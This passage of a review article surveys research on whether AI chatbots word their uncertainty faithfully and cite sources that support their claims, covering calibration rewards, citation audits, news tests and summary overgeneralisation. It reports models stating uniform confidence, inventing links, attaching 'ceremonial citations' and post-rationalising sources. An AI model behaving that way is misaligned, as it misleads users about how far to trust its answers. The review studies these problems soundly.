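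The researchers told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one such phrase per sentence when uncertain. Another language model picked out the phrases. In a manual check of 300 samples, it missed none and was right 97% of the time. Liu and Cohan kept phrases that a model used at least ten times, and they counted the absence of any hedge as a separate phrase. They computed seven measures, four of which the table gives for some of the models.

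| Model | Average error, same kind of question | Average error, different kind | Spread between phrases | Agreement of rankings across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The two error columns show how far off the guesses are when someone learns the phrases' values on one set of questions and uses them to estimate the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the guesses are off by 11 points on average when the new questions are of the same kind and by 26 points when they come from another dataset. The error is larger on a different kind of question for all 13 models. For seven of them, the phrases' values also correlate with accuracy at above 0.6, so the same hedge tends to mean more confidence on an easy dataset than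 on a hard one.

The spread, which is the standard deviation of the phrases' values divided by their mean, runs from 0.08 to 0.29 across the 13 models. If the phrases average 0.80 and the spread is 0.08, the standard deviation is about 0.06, so most phrases stand for a confidence between 0.74 and 0.86, whatever they mean in English. Liu and Cohan checked whether the models simply had no low-confidence answers to express, and found confidence on individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1. Larger models' phrases still fall into several distinct clusters within the narrow range, so they do encode a few coarse levels of confidence.

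This also explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro looks so good in the first two columns. When every phrase stands for nearly the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but a reader learns little from the phrase about any particular answer. Larger models generally had smaller errors but also a narrower spread.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that agreement depends on the unhedged sentences. When these are left out, agreement falls from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it hardly changes for Qwen3-1.7B. Readers can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but usually very little from which hedge it uses.

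Liu and Cohan also tried a system prompt that tells the model it has good access to its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that such prompts bring models' hedges closer to what human readers expect. In all four models tested, the prompt made the phrases' internal values even more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread dropped from 0.29 to 0.13.

The results cover short answers with one hedge per sentence, but a long answer can show doubt in other ways, such as by setting out two possibilities. None of the 13 models is among the leaders of late 2026, and none comes from Anthropic. Newer reasoning models may do better. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models, but they also note that longer reasoning often produces more hallucinations.

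### Asking the same question every day

Outsiders can also repeat questions to the products that people use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They annotated by hand the responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Their five criteria include whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and whether it gives materially the same answer over time.

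Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that holds in one part of the UK as though it applied throughout the country. Full Fact's title calls this a "confidence problem". A user who asks once sees an answer stated as fact and cannot tell that the chatbot will give a different one the next day.

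Answers may change from day to day for reasons other than low intrinsic confidence, such as an overnight update to the model or a new page found by a search. With 22 questions and a handful of clear failures, the report shows that the problem reaches ordinary users but gives only a rough idea of how often.

### Rewards for honest numbers

Several groups have tried to train models to report their confidence honestly. Many base the reward on a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

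Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 0.7 has an expected Brier score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the penalty is the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), its expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 0.7, 0.25 if it states 0.5, and 0.30 if it claims certainty. Squaring is essential because it makes the honest answer score best. With the unsquared gap, the expected penalty would be 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.42 for honestly stating 0.7, so training on it would teach the model to exaggerate.

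Guo, Gu and colleagues use a reward of this type in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026). After reasoning, the model states a confidence p and earns 2p − p² points if its answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. This equals one point for a right answer minus the Brier score. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which reaches its maximum of q² when p equals q. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and truthfully stating the probability that it is right. This reward applies to the entire scale of confidence, whereas the penalised tests in the previous section only affect whether a model answers.

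The training barely changed accuracy, which went from 34.5% to 35.8%. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 36% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model's stated confidence also helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

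Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a warning marker while it reasons, at steps where it seems unsure of a fact. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and none with it. The marker therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but much of that may reflect better formatting. The original model ended only 59% of its responses with the required answer line, and the trained one nearly always did.

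Rewarding a model when its stated confidence matches the correctness of its answers does not guarantee that its stated confidence will match its intrinsic confidence. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined a Llama model trained with a related method of this kind in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. When the model gave the same answer several times, it stated different confidence scores, and the scores did not track how often its answers agreed.

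### Metacognitive feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research aim directly to match a model's wording to its intrinsic confidence. (Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking.) Cohan and Yona are co-authors, so the same small group of researchers developed the target, much of the testing and this remedy.

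In the first of the method's two stages, the model learns to give every sentence a numerical confidence score. It writes a group of responses to each training question, and the researchers estimate its intrinsic confidence by repeated sampling, as above. Responses whose scores come close to that estimate earn a higher reward, with further rewards for right answers, calibration and correct formatting.

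What is new is that the model must also predict how well its scores match its confidence. Let F be the share of sentences whose scores really are close enough, and G the model's prediction of that share. The quality of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (G − F)²

If a response is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage over the group by 1 + Z. If 80% of the response's scores match and the model predicted 70%, Z is 0.99 and the multiplier is 1.99. If the model predicted 10%, the multiplier is 1.51. Among these above-average responses, training therefore gives more weight to those whose faithfulness the model predicted more accurately.

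In the second stage, a separate language model replaces each number with a suitable phrase and smooths the text. Developers can change the style for different readers without repeating the compute-intensive first stage. Human annotators preferred the results to those of an earlier fine-tuning method at least 95% of the time on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness.

Liu and colleagues trained four small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from a single dataset and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics. Faithfulness here is a refined version of the measure that gives each band of confidence equal weight. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, the researchers scored the numbers the models stated. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no extra training, only a prompt designed to improve their hedging, they scored the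 wording.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.61 | 69% |
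| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.70 | 78% |

Rewriting the numbers as words barely changed the scores. Llama's fell to 0.82 and Qwen's stayed at 0.83, so both also lead GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on wording. The trained models were about equally faithful at every level of intrinsic confidence, so uniform hedging does not explain these results. Qwen3-8B's improvement depended on the metacognitive step, but ordinary reinforcement learning had already produced most of Llama's. After the metacognitive step, Llama's intrinsic confidence also matched the truth less closely than after ordinary reinforcement learning, with a Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.20.

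Liu and colleagues trained small models specifically to match their wording to their confidence, then compared them with GPT-5 and Gemini, large models that were only instructed to do so. The comparison is good evidence that a model can learn this, but it is still unknown whether the same training would work as well on a leading model, because they trained nothing above 8 billion parameters.

Choosing the phrases is a separate problem, because people interpret words like "probably" differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each phrase as a range of probabilities that different readers might assign to it. The system corrects a model's confidence against known results, finds phrases with a similar range, and has a language model rewrite the answer. In tests on five open models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. However,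 the ranges came from language models acting as readers. A later section covers how people interpret such phrases. Yeh and colleagues also use "faithfulness" to mean how well wording matches the truth, so their figures are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

### Errors that a model repeats

After its training, Qwen3-8B still answers 43% of the questions incorrectly. Readers can now see uncertainty in its wording when its answers vary across repeated attempts. But when it gives the same wrong answer every time, its intrinsic confidence is high, so wording that faithfully matches that confidence will sound confident too.

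Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. Work by Yu and colleagues suggests another way. They point out that ordinary training for correctness gives every wrong answer the same zero reward, whether or not those answers agree with each other. A model can therefore learn to repeat one error so consistently that it appears as confident as when it is right. Their method also rewards right answers that agree with other samples and wrong answers that disagree with them.

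Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is wrong five times. If all five wrong answers are the same, each agrees with four of the seven others and earns an extra 3/7 of a point. If all five are different, each earns a full point. The training therefore makes the model's answers vary more when it is wrong. Across three model families, intrinsic confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with average AUROC rising from 0.74–0.79 to 0.80–0.87. Accuracy changed little outside the training dataset, so the improvement did not depend on storing many more facts. Many confident errors remain at these AUROC levels.

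Yona and colleagues argue that a model can match its wording to its confidence even if perfect self-knowledge is impossible. To remove all errors, a model would have to identify which of its beliefs are false, which they conjecture models cannot do. To word its answers faithfully, it only needs information it already contains. If its confidence is 0.6, for example, it has to detect that and choose wording to match. They also see a practical benefit, because a model with faithful wording can offer doubtful answers as possibilities instead of withholding them, and readers can decide which are worth checking.

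The results for small models suggest that models can learn to match their wording to their confidence. How much this helps readers depends on how well a model's consistency tracks the truth, because even wording that perfectly reflects intrinsic confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as that confidence does. At an AUROC of 0.79, a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one about four times in five. Wording that reflects this difference is far more informative than a uniform tone of certainty, but it is far from guaranteeing that a confident answer is right.

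Yona and colleagues also list several obstacles. Models seem to have well-calibrated confidence after pretraining, but the later training that makes them helpful and safe tends to make them overconfident. Training on fixed examples of "I don't know" can teach a model to express doubt about facts it knows. A model might also learn to imitate the style of doubt, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name, regardless of its actual confidence.

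### A sure answer on thin evidence

Faithful wording can also mislead when the model's facts are right. Suppose the chatbot says in all ten samples that people with insomnia slept better in a small trial, and also that the supplement helps people with insomnia. Both claims have an intrinsic confidence of 1, so a faithful answer states both without hedging, although a careful researcher would hedge the second.

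A model can also be unsure of a well-supported finding because it recalls the finding poorly. Large trials may have settled a question, but if hardly any articles in the training text mention the result, the model gives different answers from one sample to the next. A reply that matches the model's confidence will then express a lot of doubt, which a reader could easily mistake for disagreement among scientists.

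Yona and colleagues restrict their argument to short factual questions with a clear answer and explicitly set aside contested claims, so this is more a limit of their proposal than a flaw in it. They recognise that one number cannot convey why a model is uncertain, and they want models to distinguish "It depends on what you meant by X" from "I do not recall X". Their examples of reasons for uncertainty are an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge and unclear norms for its behaviour. The list would also need to include weak evidence.

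A model can show how well supported a claim is by including the evidence in its answer. "One small trial found a benefit, and nobody has repeated it" is itself a factual claim, which the model can be sure or unsure of. The reader learns from the sentence how weak the evidence is, and from any hedge how far to trust the model's account of that evidence. None of the rewards described above gives a model credit for including such a sentence.

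## Whether cited sources support what is said

A chatbot with a search tool can link to its evidence. If the sentence "people with insomnia slept better on the supplement" links to the small trial, the user can open the paper and see who took part. The link helps her only if the passage it leads to supports the sentence. A link can work and lead to a page on the right topic but still lack this property, citation support.

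### From search to citation

When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes search queries and a search engine ranks the results. The model then receives text from the top few pages, writes the answer and attaches links. "Deep research" products repeat the search many times before writing a long report. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that retrieval spreads the risk of misleading users over these steps rather than removing it.

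The search may miss the evidence that matters. A query such as "supplement improves sleep" will probably bring up articles that claim a benefit, and may miss a larger trial. Ranking can also put an old page ahead of a current one. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, describes tests by public broadcasters in which Microsoft's Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006.

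The model may also see only part of each page. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model on a laptop write cited briefs on 63 research questions and varied how much of each source it received. The sources supported 45% of the cited claims when the model saw 400 characters of each, and 58% when it saw 1,500. Chaganti then replaced the search results with the papers that the original researchers had cited on the same question. Support at 1,500 characters stayed at 58%, but the model now cited about 60% of the papers it should have. With search results, it had cited about 40%, however much text it saw. An answer can therefore have well-supported citations and still omit most of the relevant evidence.

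Conflicts between sources can disappear when the model writes the answer. Suppose the search finds both supplement trials, but the model writes that the supplement improves sleep and links only to the small one. The link leads to a real trial with a positive result, so opening it won't show the user that the system also found a negative one. In the news tests, journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading story.

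The links can be wrong in several ways. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all made up plausible addresses for nonexistent pages, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages, including a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak, but used only three. ChatGPT answered a Swiss broadcaster's question about China's exports with many figures that appeared in neither of its sources. A user who clicks the links will quickly notice a missing page or an irrelevant article, but has to read the page to find out that it lacks a particular figure.

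A citation like this is an example of legitimacy laundering, because it gives figures the apparent authority of a page that does not contain them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the figures may even be true. Yle's journalists called much the same thing "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of thorough research but do not support the claims.

### An audit of 14 research agents

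In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often citations fail in this way. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave 14 models a web search tool and, by their account, 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. Each model wrote reports with links in the text. A program that used no language model then split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with its citation. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also assigned it to the uncited sentences before it.

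Software then fetched the cited pages, and each pair went through three tests. The link test checks whether the page opens. In the relevance test, a language model judges whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence. In the support test ("Fact Check" in the paper), a language model compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence passes if the page supports it or is consistent with it. It fails if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the model's verdict is uncertain.

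| Model | Questions with a cited report | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
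| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Links from the eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models worked more than 94% of the time and led to relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. About 52 of every 100 citations by GPT-5.4 do not support the claim they are attached to. A reader who opens each link and checks only the page's topic would catch at most six of those 52.

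OpenAI's models always produced a cited report and wrote the most citations. Anthropic's models sometimes failed to produce one, but two of them had the highest rates of claims supported by the cited sources. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model that draws on more pages is more likely to mix up what each one contains. The pattern is only rough, though, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5.

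To test the idea directly, they limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make for a report.

| Maximum tool calls | Supported claims, GPT-5.4 | Supported claims, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so both models kept finding suitable pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. But a longer search may lead to a more detailed report, and detailed claims are harder to support. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It doesn't contradict Chaganti's result, because Chaganti gave the model more text from each source, while extra tool calls mainly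 bring in more sources.

### Problems with the measurement

The paper calls its support scores "factual accuracy", but they measure whether the cited page supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A correct sentence fails if the page doesn't mention the fact, just as a sentence fails if the page contradicts it, although these are very different problems for someone about to act on the answer.

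The judge is itself a language model. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. For the relevance test, it received only 5,000 characters of each cited page, or roughly 800 words. They also don't say whether the support test had the same limit. If it did, a claim supported only on the tenth page of a long document would count as unsupported.

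Assigning one citation to several sentences also affects the results. For a four-sentence paragraph with a single link at the end, the program creates four pairs, and if the source was cited only for the last sentence, the other three may fail. Longer reports could contain more such paragraphs, which would exaggerate the decline with search depth. But readers face the same ambiguity, because the paragraph doesn't show how many sentences the link covers.

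Some of the reported success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are also impossible with 130 questions, but every rate in the table is possible with 30. The paper gives no counts for the search-depth experiment. Opus 4.6's percentages could come from as few as 5 citations at two tool calls and 49 at fifty, so small changes in its curve may be noise. In the main comparison, leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, yet GPT-5.4's support rate was 48%, higher than its rate at any limit of ten or more calls in the search-depth experiment, so the choice of questions probably has a large effect.

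Several of these choices lower the support figures, so the true rates may be higher. The choices don't easily explain such a wide gap between relevance and support, but a judge that reads the whole source would provide better evidence.

### Whether web search reduces hallucination

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built such a judge for their benchmark *HalluHard*, which has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims throughout. The judge, also a language model, picks out individual claims and searches for the cited works. It can download full texts, including PDFs, and reads the passages closest to the claim.

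A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or if the cited work does not support the claim. This is broader than the usual meaning of the word, because it includes true claims with unsuitable sources. In one case, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but SimpleQA was designed to have questions whose answers do not change over time. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented packages and functions instead. A single one makes the whole response count as hallucinated.

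Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of claims that counted as hallucinated, or the percentage of responses for programming.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
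| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search lowered hallucination on average, by about half for Opus 4.5. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus 4.5 on programming. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so both increases could easily be due to chance.

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also separated wrong references from unsupported content. With search, the share of claims with a wrong reference fell from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5. The share with unsupported content fell from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5. So in about seven eighths of GPT-5.2's remaining failures and about three quarters of Opus 4.5's, the reference is correct but the work does not support the claim. Search leaves fewer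 failures, but they take longer to find because the user has to read the source.

Part of the reason may be that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which more often cited encyclopaedias. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore reflect easier sources as much as more careful reading.

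Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation. On questions that require citations, the hallucination rate rose from turn to turn.

The judge is better tested than the one in the PricewaterhouseCoopers audit. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched the joint decision of two human annotators 88% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. But this check covered only about 120 claims from ten answers, all on research questions.

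The two audits produced fairly similar results. HalluHard found that 52% of GPT-5.2's claims on research questions lacked support, while Onweller and colleagues found 41%. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 30% and 23%. The comparison is rough because the questions differed. But the HalluHard judge could consult full texts, so truncated pages are unlikely to have caused most of the failures that Onweller and colleagues found.

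OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and there seems to be no comparable audit of them. More capable models generally hallucinated less in HalluHard, so the newer ones may well do better. But support dropped from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so a newer model isn't certain to improve.

### How journalists graded news answers

For the BBC and EBU study, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, in 14 languages. The questions ranged from "Where is Elon Musk from?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?". Journalists from each broadcaster then rated the answers, 2,709 in all, for sourcing, accuracy, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They also checked whether the assistant had added a slant to the broadcaster's reporting.

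They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. These include claims that the cited page doesn't support, answers without any sources, and statements about sources that are false or can't be checked. Accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, missing context 14%, and confusion of opinion with fact 6%. The categories overlap because one answer can have several problems.

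Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of sourcing problems. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%, close to the rate of accuracy problems. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to Radio France" but linked to something else or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the researchers suspect that Gemini followed the request only in its wording. Users who don't add such a request may see the problem less often.

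However, all four assistants were between 18% and 22% on accuracy. An assistant can therefore be about as accurate as its competitors but give readers far fewer ways to check its answers.

The graders work for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and they often judged how an assistant had treated their own reporting. Nobody graded human-written answers the same way for comparison. The examples in the study are concrete enough to check, but each journalist decided for themselves whether a problem counted as "some" or "significant".

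The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. On BBC questions alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Sourcing problems fell to 10–15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The first round covered 362 answers and the second 237, with some differences in method and product version.

The EBU does not seem to have repeated the international study in 2026. It was still citing the 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. Full Fact's more recent daily tests also found that chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Full Fact used different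 questions and criteria from the EBU, so its results cannot show whether sourcing has improved since 2025.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Even when a source supports a claim, the model may not have used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. For a citation to be faithful, the document must also be one that the system retrieved, and it must have had a causal influence on the statement. (This is a different property from the faithful uncertainty of the previous section.)

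Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may instead answer "Berlin" from its training and then look for a document that matches, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Citing the first document would then be correct but unfaithful, and citing the nightlife page would be both incorrect and unfaithful. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and searching for sources afterwards.

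A correct citation lets a reader check a single claim, whatever the model did, but it doesn't establish that the answer depended on the cited source. Suppose the chatbot has learned from many articles that the supplement improves sleep, and it attaches the small trial afterwards. It might have given the same answer with a different link if the search had returned only the larger trial. The small trial is real evidence, but a user would be mistaken to assume that the chatbot weighed what it found.

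An answer does not show which documents influenced it, so Wallat and colleagues tested for influence indirectly. If a model answers from a document, adding irrelevant text to the other documents should not change its citation. The researchers put questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, to Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from sources. They then copied short phrases from its answers, usually two to four tokens, into other documents and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

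Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still available.

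Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked: they ran the same documents without the added phrase and subtracted the share of cases in which the model cited the document anyway. That share was zero for documents the model had not cited before, so the main measure was sound. For documents it already cited elsewhere in the answer, a simple count is misleading, because the model cited them in 79% to 90% of cases with the added phrase but in all cases without it. When they counted only citations attached to the copied claim, the effect was 11% to 20%. Without a similar control, the 55% in the earlier study is hard to interpret.

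On the main measure, the citation moved in 14%, 9% and 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, though the pooled figure is nearer one in eight. These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the studies used different models, chose the phrases differently and counted different answers, so we cannot conclude from the gap that one model is more faithful than the other. The rates also vary too much between question sets for a single percentage to describe a model.

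Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another weakness in the test. Adding the phrase puts some of the claim's words in the document, so a model told to use only the documents provided could reasonably cite it. The researchers did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation.

They then examined whether training for correct answers also improves citations. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Given the same five documents as the original model, none of the agents cited more faithfully than it did. One, R-Search, did slightly worse on the web pages, at 6% instead of 3%. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and the agents could not run their own searches, as they had during training. Within those limits, the result is what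 we would expect from their training, because an agent that answers correctly gets the same reward whichever document it cites.

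## How doubt is lost in summaries and handovers

Later readers may not see the careful hedges and sound citations in an AI system's answer. The first reader might paste the answer into a report, a colleague might have a chatbot shorten the report, and someone else might put the short version on a slide. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported output into polished text that no longer shows the uncertainty.

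The small supplement trial might travel like this (the details are again invented):

| Stage | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | "Among 40 adults with insomnia, those who took the supplement slept nine minutes longer than those on placebo. Larger trials should test this." | |
| Summary | "The supplement may help people with insomnia sleep longer." | Sample size, size of the effect, past tense, the authors' caution |
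| Slide | "Supplement improves sleep" | "May", and the people with insomnia |
| An assistant's stored memory | "The supplement improves sleep." | Any link to the slide or the trial |
| A new answer | "Because this supplement improves sleep, it is a good choice for shift workers." | The claim is now a premise |

Each step is small. The summary is fair to the trial, and the slide is a plausible heading for the summary. But the last model receives an unqualified statement and cannot recover the nine minutes or the forty participants. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that stored memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that later sessions reuse a passing remark as if it were established. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, argue similarly that an early guess can shape an agent's later decisions without any signal of failure. Neither paper measures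 how often this happens, but other researchers have measured several of the steps.

### What summaries of research leave out

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all are now several generations old. They summarised 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

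Two coders marked a text as generalised if it stated a result as a claim about a whole category without any quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), in the present tense, or as a recommendation. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained such a conclusion and the original did not. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with the first two.

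One of the abstracts reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the dose, the placebo comparison, the 26-week duration and the lack of effect on body mass index. ChatGPT-4 replaced four effect sizes from a study of climate disinformation with the word "significantly".

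Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the abstracts, but models differed widely. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The table shows what percentage of each model's summaries of the 100 abstracts contained one, for the models that received all three of the researchers' prompts.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
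|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Asking the model not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they did not test this explanation.

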